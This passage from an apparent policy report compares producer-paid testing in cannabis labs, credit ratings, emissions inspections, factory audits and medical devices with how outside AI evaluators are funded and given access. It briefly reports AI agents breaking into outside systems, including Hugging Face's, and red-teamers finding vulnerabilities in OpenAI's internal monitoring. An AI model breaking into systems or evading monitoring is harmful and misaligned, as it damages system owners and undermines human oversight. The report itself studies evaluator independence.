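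Undark found a clearer example in Oregon's records for January 2018 to January 2023, in which a branch of PREE Laboratories reported significantly more THC than its competitors. The branch handled less than 2% of the state's samples in 2019, but growers began moving to it in early 2020, and for most of 2022 it ran more tests than any other laboratory in Oregon. More than four in five growers that switched to it saw their average THC rise. Some might have seen a rise anyway, because reported THC was climbing across the state. However, the Portland Business Journal reported that employees were caught adding kief, a THC-rich powder, to samples. A manager whom PREE promoted in 2025 conceded that someone had spiked samples and said the company had fixed the problem.

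Growers and laboratories both describe clients shopping for high THC results. Graves told Undark about sending a joint to three companies and using whichever reported the most THC. Jeffery Havard, who runs an Oklahoma laboratory, said potential clients had asked to pay for higher numbers. Patrick Trujillo, who directs a laboratory in Oregon, said clients would leave for a more obliging competitor even if it charged twice as much.

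Several laboratories say refusing has nearly ruined them. The owner of a Pennsylvania laboratory said lab shopping had almost put it out of business, according to MJBizDaily's *Lack of standards, dubious business practices threaten to upend cannabis testing industry* (2021). Executives of two California laboratories, Anresco and Infinite Chemical Analysis Labs, told MJBizDaily in 2023 that nearly all their cannabis clients had left. A laboratory that loses customers because it is slow or expensive might blame dishonest rivals instead, and one that complains about cheating may have broken rules itself. Trujillo's company, for example, paid Oregon a fine for what Trujillo called minor errors. Still, the complaints come from several states and match the Oregon records.

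Oklahoma officials acknowledged in 2026 that lab shopping was still an issue, according to MJBizDaily's *THC potency inflation, lab shopping continuing in Oklahoma cannabis* (2026). The number of licensed laboratories in the state fell from a peak of 31 in 2022 to 13 in July 2026. The count alone doesn't show whether the laboratories that closed were honest or lenient.

### Mould

An inflated potency figure mainly cheats the buyer, but a false pass for contamination could make someone ill. Growers can't sell a failed batch as it is, so they must treat or destroy it. In his four-state data, Kahn found laboratories with too many yeast and mould results just under the legal limit, much like the bunching of potency results just above 20% THC.

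Laboratories also differ in how often they find contaminants. In Mississippi, one laboratory found *Aspergillus*, a mould that can cause serious infections, in none of 1,636 samples, a second in 0.23% of 2,151, and a third in 2.5% of 320. Different clients and methods could explain part of that spread. Kahn says that laboratories that test honestly find 12% to 16% of flower above Massachusetts's limit of 10,000 colony-forming units per gram. But Kahn decides which laboratories count as honest, so the benchmark partly depends on the conclusion it supports.

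Maryland's regulators suspected that the state's pass rates for yeast and mould were inflated. According to Undark, they required a more accurate test and temporarily made the limit ten times more lenient. The failure rate rose, even though the new limit should have let more products pass. One regulator thought that laboratories had become more willing to report the worst batches once they no longer had to fail so many of their clients. The more accurate test could also have raised the failure rate, and because Maryland made both changes together, nobody can separate their effects.

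### Praxis

The best-documented case of potency inflation involves Praxis Laboratory in Centralia, Washington. THC content is the weight of the THC divided by the weight of the sample, so recording a lower sample weight raises the percentage. *Centralia pot lab may be the first in WA to lose its certification* (Stang, 2021) reports that state inspectors counted 1,190 falsified weights between May and August 2020. More than 99% of the changes lowered the recorded weight, whereas honest mistakes would have raised it about as often as they lowered it. For 292 samples, the reduction was exactly 20%, which raises the reported THC by 25%, enough to turn 16% into 20%.

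Keegan Skeate, a data analyst at Praxis, exposed the changes. A technician told Skeate in 2018 that the THC figures in a major client's paperwork didn't match those she had entered. In January 2020, Skeate secretly installed software that saved every version of the laboratory's results, and took the evidence to the state three months later. Inspectors arrived in September, and Praxis's owner fired Skeate less than three weeks later.

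According to Stang, Praxis sent correct results to the state's database and inflated results to the growers, who put the inflated numbers on their labels. Zoorob's method relies on state records, so it would have missed this scheme.

Two growers accounted for 1,019 of the 1,190 altered results. Skeate suspected that Praxis wanted to keep its biggest clients, which would fit the inflation condition, but large clients would also have more altered results because they send more samples. State officials found no evidence that any grower had asked for the changes, and two of the three most affected growers said they never had. However, a laboratory that knows what its clients want may alter results without being asked.

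The Washington State Liquor and Cannabis Board's *Cannabis Testing Lab Praxis Shut Down for Falsifying Test Results* (2020) said the lab had falsified more than 1,200 tests and accused its owner of trying to destroy evidence. The owner denied this and said the missing data were on backup servers. Praxis called the state's decision an error based on inaccurate information. It closed permanently while suspended and still contesting the loss of its certification.

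### Assured

Assured Testing Laboratories opened in Massachusetts in February 2023. According to Undark, it tested about 1% of the state's samples that spring and more than a third by the autumn of 2024. Undark found that other laboratories with low failure rates had also gained business at the expense of stricter ones. Assured's growth alone would be weak evidence of lab shopping, because any new laboratory that survives grows quickly from a low base.

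The Massachusetts Cannabis Control Commission suspended Assured's licence from 4 July 2025. The suspension order, which Assured attached to its lawsuit, *Verified Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), concerns yeast and mould tests over roughly the previous year. Assured reported 10 failures in 17,565 samples, about 0.06%. At the industry-wide rate of 4.5%, it would have reported about 790.

Dimitrios Pelekoudas, Assured's chief executive, told Undark that the laboratory had advised growers on how to reduce mould. Data the commission obtained from Assured's testing equipment showed that 544 of the 18,246 samples tested for microbes, about 3%, exceeded the limit. Good advice might explain a failure rate of 3% instead of 4.5%, but not why Assured reported almost no failures. Assured also reported no detectable yeast or mould in 7,183 samples in which its equipment had measured amounts within the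 legal limit.

When a result was over the limit, Assured's written procedure was to inform the client, ask for new material, test that, and report the new result instead of the original. This gave the grower another chance to pass without changing laboratories. Massachusetts law requires laboratories to report contamination within 72 hours, and a grower can sell a failed batch untreated only if it passes a retest at the same laboratory and then another at a second one. The commission called Assured's practice an intentional effort to conceal failures on behalf of its clients.

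Assured argued in its lawsuit that the dispute was essentially about reporting data, that the commission had clarified its reporting rules only in April 2025, and that it had suspended the licence without a hearing or evidence of current danger. The company later dropped the suit and settled without admitting wrongdoing. MJBizDaily's *Massachusetts cannabis testing lab reopens after fraud suspension* (2025) lists the terms: a $300,000 fine, a year's suspension for Pelekoudas, a new quality control manager, and an independent auditor to review the raw test data. Assured itself contracts with the auditor, which creates a similar conflict of interest, but the raw data must also go to the state every two weeks.

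The laboratory reopened on 15 September 2025. Its interim chief executive, Tom Moore, said that Assured had tested every sample, that retesting failed samples had been allowed at the time, and that some former clients had already returned. In 2026 the commission gave Assured more time to pay, and the total rose to $310,000, according to the Cannabis Control Commission's *Second Amendment of the Final Order and Stipulated Agreement* (2026).

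The closure probably cost Assured more than the fine. In its lawsuit, Assured estimated that a shutdown would cost it hundreds of thousands of dollars a week, and it was shut for about ten weeks. Even at $200,000 a week, the loss would be $2 million. Assured had reason to exaggerate its losses in court, but a regulator that can close a laboratory has a stronger deterrent than one that can only fine it. The commission did less to protect people who had bought the cannabis. A month after the suspension, it told consumers that they could destroy or return products Assured had tested, but it did not order a recall, as MJBizDaily reported in *Mass. cannabis regulators warn consumers after testing lab suspension* (2025).

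### Enforcement in other states

Penalties vary widely. In 2020, Nevada suspended Certified Ag Labs and fined it $70,000 for potency results that the state called inaccurate and misleading, then let the lab reopen. The company stood by its data. Michigan's long dispute with Viridis Laboratories ended in August 2025 with a settlement that revoked licences, required the remaining site to close and permanently banned the three majority owners from the state's industry, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Why founders of marijuana testing company were banned from Michigan's industry* (2025). In September 2024, Oregon sent violation notices to eight of its eleven licensed laboratories. Four faced closure for allegedly spiking samples, and the rest lesser charges.

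Arizona's inspectors found unusually direct evidence that a client's wishes had affected a test result. Kaycha Labs, a chain with laboratories in nine states, had rerun potency tests "per client request" without a valid scientific reason, and had processed the client's samples differently from other clients' samples. The inspectors concluded that the retests were biased upward. Arizona fined Kaycha $88,500 in 2025, but inspectors found another problem with its potency tests in June 2026. By September, Kaycha had paid half the fine and was still open, as MJBizDaily reported in *Arizona cannabis testing lab keeps breaking rules, but stays open* (2026).

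## Evidence from other industries where producers pay for certification

Legal cannabis is a young industry whose rules vary by state, so its laboratories might be unusually prone to inflating results. Evidence from four other markets helps to test this. In each, private firms judge a product or a business, and the party being judged often pays them.

| Market | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | What the tester judges |
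|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | The company issuing the bond, though the two largest agencies rate nearly all US corporate bonds anyway | Investors until the early 1970s, mainly issuers since | The risk of default |
| Vehicle emissions inspections in New York | The car's owner | The owner, at a price fixed by the state | Whether the car's emissions controls work |
| Factory labour audits | Usually the brand that buys the goods | The brand, or else the factory or its agent | Violations of a code of conduct |
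| Medical devices in Europe | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Whether the device and its production meet safety rules |

### Credit ratings

Rating agencies used to charge investors for their ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that this system depended on stopping customers from sharing the ratings they had bought, and that agencies abandoned it just as cheap photocopying spread. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but Standard and Poor's (S&P) did not do so until July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds, with issuers paying Moody's and investors paying S&P.

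Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. This increase lowered the yield investors demanded by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974.

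Comparing S&P with Moody's rules out anything that raised all ratings at once, but something else might have changed at S&P in 1974. That is less likely because, in the published version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues (2012) report that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. A general loosening of standards should have raised the ratings of small, safe bonds as well.

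However, higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, and S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the switch at both agencies and finds that once issuers paid an agency, its ratings predicted default more accurately and promptly, relative to those of an agency paid by investors. One possible reason is that, according to Becker and Milbourn, agencies consider a company's private information only if the company pays for the rating. A fee may therefore give an agency better information as well as a motive to be generous. Charging issuers probably raised S&P's ratings, but it is less clear that investors were worse off.

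Becker and Milbourn studied how competition, rather than payment, affected credit rating agencies. Fitch, which competes with Moody's and S&P, issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved under more and less competition.

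Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's rivals gave higher ratings where Fitch gained more market share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. When they compared each company only with itself over time and adjusted for its finances, the estimate fell to one in nine and was statistically less certain.

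The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

Ratings shopping is a poor explanation for this. Moody's and S&P rated essentially all US corporate bonds sold to the public, and published the rating even if the issuer refused to pay, so issuers could not suppress a bad one. Becker and Milbourn think that competition instead reduced the future profits that an agency could protect by being accurate. In the inflation condition, a third agency lowered L, the profit at risk when a tester loses its reputation.

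Fitch did not enter industries at random, though, and it might have grown fastest where ratings were about to rise or where default was hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn found that its growth was unrelated to an industry's profits or demand for debt, and that accounting figures predicted default as well where Fitch was strong as they did elsewhere. These checks make competition a more plausible explanation, but they cannot rule out every other difference between industries.

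*Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation* (Covitz and Harrison, 2004) is more reassuring. It found that conflicts of interest had no important influence on rating changes, and that concern for reputation was the main motive. The study matched about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P with the prices of the companies' bonds to see how far the market had anticipated downgrades. An agency that wanted to protect a client could delay a downgrade, giving prices more time to fall first.

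The two results conflict less than they appear to. Covitz and Harrison's data ran from 1997 to 2002, when Fitch was starting to build its share, so they mostly describe a market with two strong agencies. Covitz and Harrison also studied downgrades. A late downgrade embarrasses an agency because everyone can see that the bond's price has already fallen, but few people will notice that a first rating was one step too generous. Agencies may have been more careful about errors that investors could see.

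### Vehicle emissions inspections

New York State licenses private businesses, most of them repair shops, to test whether cars pollute too much. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined a period when the state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Stations could therefore attract customers by passing their cars, but not by charging less.

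The fee is small compared with what a station earns from a regular customer's repairs. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, which cost its owner more than $2,200 a year in service and repairs. The typical gross margin on that work was 50%. Failing a car put this income at risk, because owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. A failed car might also need repairs, but the owner could have them done elsewhere.

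Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. After adjusting for the neighbourhood and for each car's make, model, age and mileage, they found that each extra rival within 0.2 miles of a station was associated with a rise of 0.089 percentage points in its pass rate. Only 7% of cars failed, so this rise means that about one in every 80 cars that would have failed passed instead. Bennett and colleagues estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if no station had had a rival nearby.

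Areas with many stations differ from areas with few in other ways too, so Bennett and colleagues also looked at cases where competition should make no difference. One was a group of 442 stations that tested only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police department or a university, and so had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Competition also did not measurably raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

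The way mechanics cheat provides another check. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer, and a mechanic can erase them just beforehand, but this also resets the "readiness indicators", which show whether the computer has had enough driving time to look for faults again. The rules let cars from model years 1996 to 2000 pass with two indicators unset, but newer cars with only one, so this trick works better on older cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points, and that of the newer ones by almost nothing. Older cars also fail more often, which gives a lenient station more failures to overturn, but that alone probably would not reduce the effect on newer cars to nearly zero.

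Stations less than a year old responded to nearby rivals more strongly than established ones did. The new stations had few regular customers, could not offer a lower introductory price, and often went out of business quickly. The rapid growth of PREE's Oregon branch and of Assured in Massachusetts suggests that leniency can help a cannabis laboratory win customers in the same way.

Bennett and colleagues caution that they cannot prove competition caused the leniency, because stations choose where to open. They also infer false passes from averages, so they cannot identify which cars should have failed. But the effect appears where customers can switch stations and cheating is easy, and it mostly disappears elsewhere. That pattern is hard to explain without leniency.

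### Factory labour audits

Brands that buy from factories abroad often require them to follow a code of conduct covering subjects such as child labour, wages and fire safety, and hire auditors to check that they comply. The brand usually decides which factories to audit and whether it or the factory will pay. The payer can therefore vary while the brand still chooses the auditor, which is rare in the other markets.

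*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed one large auditing company's records of 16,795 audits from 2004 to 2009, covering 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The study compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid.

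This suggests that payment matters even when the client doesn't choose the tester. Factories may have picked the auditor in only the 751 audits that followed an outside certification scheme's rules. People whom Short and colleagues interviewed said that a factory's record of violations did not influence whether brands asked it to pay, so the finding is less likely to have arisen because brands asked only their best-behaved suppliers to pay. But payment was a background variable in the study, so it got less scrutiny than the main hypotheses.

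Familiarity had a smaller effect. Auditors reported 4% fewer violations when their team included someone who had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues adjusted for the number of earlier audits, since factories improve between visits and a second audit found nearly one violation fewer than the first. Returning auditors may have grown friendly with the managers, or they may have rechecked the problems they already knew about and missed new ones. The records don't show which explanation is right, but a new auditor could help in either case.

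The audit team's gender makeup and training mattered about as much as who paid. Teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams, and each additional training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with about 0.14 more violations reported per audit. A brand that took over paying for audits but sent a poorly trained team might gain little.

The study counts only the violations that auditors reported, and nobody knows how many they missed. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits. If auditors overlook such hazards regardless of who pays them, the 8% difference understates how unreliable the audits are.

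### Breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that regulators had not cleared for use in people. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified that the implants met safety rules. It acted as a "notified body", a private organisation that a manufacturer chooses and pays to approve its devices for sale in Europe. AP reported that PIP went bankrupt and could not compensate the women whose implants leaked, so they sued TÜV Rheinland.

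TÜV maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). A French court held it liable in 2013, but an appeals court cleared it two years later, so hundreds of women would have to return their damages. France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, overturned that decision in 2018 and ruled that a certifier must be vigilant when it has evidence of a possible problem (Medical Xpress, 2018).

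In February 2021, the appeals court in Aix-en-Provence found TÜV liable, the first such finding by an appeals court in the PIP affair, according to the court's press release (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). The court held that TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. Comparing those two figures would have required no laboratory work. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that the court awarded €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 plaintiffs, about €40 million in all.

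Three months later, a Paris appeals court also found TÜV negligent in a case brought by 2,700 women, according to Reuters' *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal* (2021). Some awards were much larger than €3,000. In 2023, the Aix court ordered TÜV to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

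The law remained unsettled. TÜV Rheinland stressed in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that several appeals courts had reached very different decisions within months of one another. The Court of Cassation partly overturned the 2021 Aix judgment in *Arrêt n° 299 FS-B* (2023). In two further rulings in 2024, it held that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by warning signs, that might have revealed the defect (both summarised in Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

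These rulings concern negligence and do not establish that TÜV ignored anything to please PIP. A certifier paid by the state might also have missed the fraud, and one scandal cannot show how often certifiers fail. But being paid by PIP gave TÜV little commercial reason to look harder, since an unannounced visit costs money and may annoy the client. TÜV could also describe the production process honestly without testing what was inside an implant.

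### When producer-paid testing works better or worse

Unlike an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, these studies did not randomly assign who paid. The markets also differ in many ways. Comparing them can suggest which conditions keep a paid tester accurate, but not how much each one contributes.

Reputation works better when mistakes come to light quickly. Bond defaults are rare, and agencies rate many bonds ten or twenty years before they mature, so a generous rating may go unnoticed for years. Becker and Milbourn contrast this with stock analysts, who make short-term predictions. Other researchers have found that competition improves analysts' work. Faster feedback may be only part of the reason, because the investors who use analysts' recommendations also pay for them indirectly.

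A certifier's incentive to be lenient also depends on whether the people who choose it are hurt by its mistakes. A driver whose polluting car passes has no reason to complain, and the people who breathe the exhaust do not choose the testing station, so a reputation for leniency attracts customers. Bond issuers want high ratings too, but a rating is worth less to them if investors stop believing it, which gives agencies some reason to be accurate. The brands that commission factory audits risk a scandal if the auditor misses something, and they usually choose the auditor. That may be why letting the factory pay had a fairly small effect.

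In New York, a driver whose car failed inspection could have it retested at another station for as little as $11, which made it easy to shop for a lenient one. The state could also check stations cheaply, and in 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and covert audits, including at least one at every station. These audits, together with complaints from the public, led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109, equal to about 1.5% of the stations in the study. Stations that faced more competition still tended to be more lenient during those years. A test that is harder to fake may do more than audits to prevent leniency, since competition had almost no effect on results for cars that were allowed only one unset indicator.

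Retesting is less useful when the thing being tested can change between tests. A factory can unlock its fire exits the morning after an audit, so a second auditor who finds them unlocked has not proved the first one wrong. PIP's purchasing records would have been a better check because the company could not change how much gel its supplier had already sold it.

Large clients have more influence. S&P's ratings rose after 1974 for the bonds likely to bring it higher fees. But testers can also give in to small clients if nearly all of them want the same thing, as New York's drivers did. The results for fleet vehicles and luxury cars suggest that customers' ability to switch testers mattered more there than their size.

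Liability can give a tester a reason to be careful even when its clients want leniency. In TÜV's case, liability came slowly. A court first held the company liable in 2013, and French judges were still working out a certifier's duties in 2024. The effect of liability also depends on what those duties are. If a certifier only has to inspect paperwork and procedures, it can do so and still approve a dangerous product. The 2024 rulings give certifiers a stronger reason to make unannounced inspections, but they don't show that certifiers now do so.

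Regulators may be able to act faster than courts. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that, from 2000 to 2016, pressure from regulators made agencies less likely to inflate ratings of government debt to gain market share.

The effect of adding competitors varies more than any of these. A second tester can expose the first one's errors as well as lure away its clients. In New York, the first nearby rival mattered about three times as much as the average one, and pass rates kept rising until there were about five or six rivals. Becker and Milbourn conclude that reputation works best in rating agencies when competition is modest. But they also cite a study of insurance ratings that found an improvement when S&P entered a market that A.M. Best had dominated.

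The kind of competitor may matter as much as the number of competitors. In the study of government debt, ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after DBRS did. DBRS was relatively lenient, so the larger agencies did not simply copy their rivals, and may have found it more profitable to be known as stricter.

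## Who pays, chooses and gives access to AI evaluators today

AI developers run most of their reported tests themselves, and few outside organisations are available to run the rest. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of private evaluators. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test frontier models. Participation is largely voluntary, and only a few developers take part.

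### The funding map

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it, and then to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear repeatedly across developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

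A count like this gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a three-month investigation, so it doesn't show how much the outside tests mattered when a developer decided whether to release a model.

The evaluators' money comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some overlap would arise by chance in any small field, but researchers found significantly more concentration than chance allocation alone would produce. The *Funders* page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI capabilities, lists $22.7 million from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026 alone, after $8.5 million in April 2025. Dependence on a donor can also bias an evaluator, though perhaps in the opposite direction from dependence on a developer. A foundation that worries about catastrophic AI risk may prefer to fund evaluators that find such risk.

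The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. Outside testing is more common than the map suggests if developers use testers without naming them, and less independent if evaluators don't disclose fees from developers. The study cannot establish which gap is larger. It recommends more transparency and a wider base of funders.

### Nonprofits, companies and government institutes

Donations fund most of METR's work. METR says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and that a small part of its income comes from a technical contract with the European AI Office. Its donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and AISI, which is itself an evaluator. METR's *Updates* page reports commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026, so METR can afford to refuse developers' fees.

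According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, so the stricter rule closes an indirect route by which a developer's success could help fund its evaluator.

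Commercial evaluators such as Irregular and Apollo Research need revenue, and developers are the obvious customers. Under OpenAI's terms, a paid evaluator depends on the company for its fee, its next contract and permission to publish. Cannabis laboratories are in a similar position with the growers whose products they test, but they have many more potential clients.

Companies that evaluate AI sometimes criticise developers. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access to models, outside evaluators and governments might soon struggle to make or check rigorous claims about loss of control. This is some evidence that commercial ties have not silenced Apollo. But criticising terms across the industry is easier than publishing a damaging finding about one client, and deeper access would also help Apollo's business.

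Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, so neither institute needs developers' fees. Both still need developers' cooperation to test models before release, which puts some pressure on them to please developers. A government that hopes to attract AI investment, or that buys AI systems itself, may also have reasons to prefer a mild report.

It also does not guarantee the capacity to run tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint testing exercises by an international network of ten government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from annotating data to designing tasks on fraud and impersonation, but the published record does not show it running a model itself.

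### Dependence without a fee

An evaluator can depend on a developer for several things besides money. Adan and colleagues distinguish control over an evaluation's design from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access needed to run it. An evaluator may choose every question in a test and still be unable to run it without someone else's permission. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but free computing credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them.

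Adan and colleagues applied this scheme to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Evaluators that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. This follows partly from the definition, which counts the ability to keep testing without the provider's approval as part of independence. Still, evaluators' lack of control over infrastructure is a weakness that a ban on fees would not fix.

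METR takes no fee from developers, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. (Tokens are the units of text by which developers measure and price the use of their models.) A theft gives some idea of the amounts. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March 2026 and used $600,000 worth of credits, which went unnoticed for weeks, according to *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026). The sum doesn't show how much METR normally uses, but METR wasn't paying for the tokens, and most small organisations would notice sooner if they were losing that much of their own money.

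Credits are probably a smaller problem than access to unreleased models. METR could spend some of its $71 million on access to public models, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a quarrel with any one of them could deprive it of a large part of what it studies. In the inflation condition, R would then represent lost access rather than lost profit.

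Developers can also control how much time an evaluator has to test a model. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers demand "razor-thin" turnaround times. Hurried testers miss more problems, so a short deadline benefits the developer even if the reason for it is innocent, such as a competitor's release date.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice any of this. The most restricted of METR's six confidentiality levels covers evaluation timelines and the name of the developer it is working with. Staff refer to such work by codename. The policy protects commercial secrets, and developers might refuse access without it. But outsiders who don't know that an evaluation has begun can't ask why no report appeared. Likewise, in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, bond issuers can hide unfavourable ratings when outsiders don't know the ratings were sought.

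People move between evaluators and developers, or may hope to. Barnes wrote that METR's recruiting was limited partly by its fundraising, because AI companies were offering "skyrocketing" pay. A researcher who might later want a job at a developer has a reason not to offend that developer now. Charnock and colleagues suggest contractual cooling-off periods, during which an evaluator's staff could not go to work for certain companies. They propose these to protect trade secrets, but the periods would also make it harder for developers to reward evaluators' staff with jobs.

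Friendships between evaluators and developers' staff can also create conflicts of interest. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No" and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself from work on Anthropic. Gyges is a critic drawing on METR's disclosures, and social ties do not show that any finding was wrong. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure may be a weak remedy, though, because it sometimes made bias worse in research that Church and Kuang describe.

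The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, published minimum operating conditions for their work in 2025. Dave and colleagues note that the conditions cover model access, pay that depends on results, and recusal. Adan and colleagues add that they require enough time and computing power for thorough testing, and leave the evaluator in charge of scope, methods and presentation. An evaluator can refuse work that falls short of these terms, but may be reluctant to because there are so few developers to study.

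### The commitments of September 2026

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. The promises followed a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first promise in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, and named METR as an example. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how models were trained and how the finished models behaved. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now."

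Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar commitment to employee-like access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Evaluators had already tried shorter visits. METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March, and METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material to review at OpenAI that they delegated substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities.

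Anthropic's longer arrangement with METR became public on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given six METR evaluators workspace and company equipment. Anthropic chose all the organisations involved. It said it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

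### Accenture's interests in Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on 18 September, soon after Amodei's essay. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation, an average of at least $400 million a year between them. The $71 million that donors committed to METR over six months is far smaller, though neither figure measures annual spending on evaluations.

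Accenture has commercial reasons to want Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to do well. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. Accenture therefore evaluates a company that is its client, supplier and business partner. Even if a government paid for the evaluations, Accenture would still have an interest in selling services built on Claude.

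Some of these ties could make Accenture more careful, because it relies on Claude and recommends it to clients, and would suffer if the model turned out to be unsafe. Accenture also has many other clients and a reputation to protect. But it could protect its own business by reporting a worrying finding privately to Anthropic, without informing the public. And as Moore and colleagues argued about audit firms, the people responsible for one account may have more to lose than their firm does if they upset the client.

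This arrangement fits poorly with the standard Anthropic later set. Besides ruling out equity, Anthropic said in October that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture as a whole may be large enough to meet that standard, but a team inside Faculty that works mainly on Anthropic's models would find it harder.

### What Anthropic let METR publish

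Kalkar and colleagues warn that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluation. In covering METR's terms at Anthropic, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes stressed that it could require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. A company can give up a veto over conclusions and still require redactions, and this difference became important within weeks.

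On 5 November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks, and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

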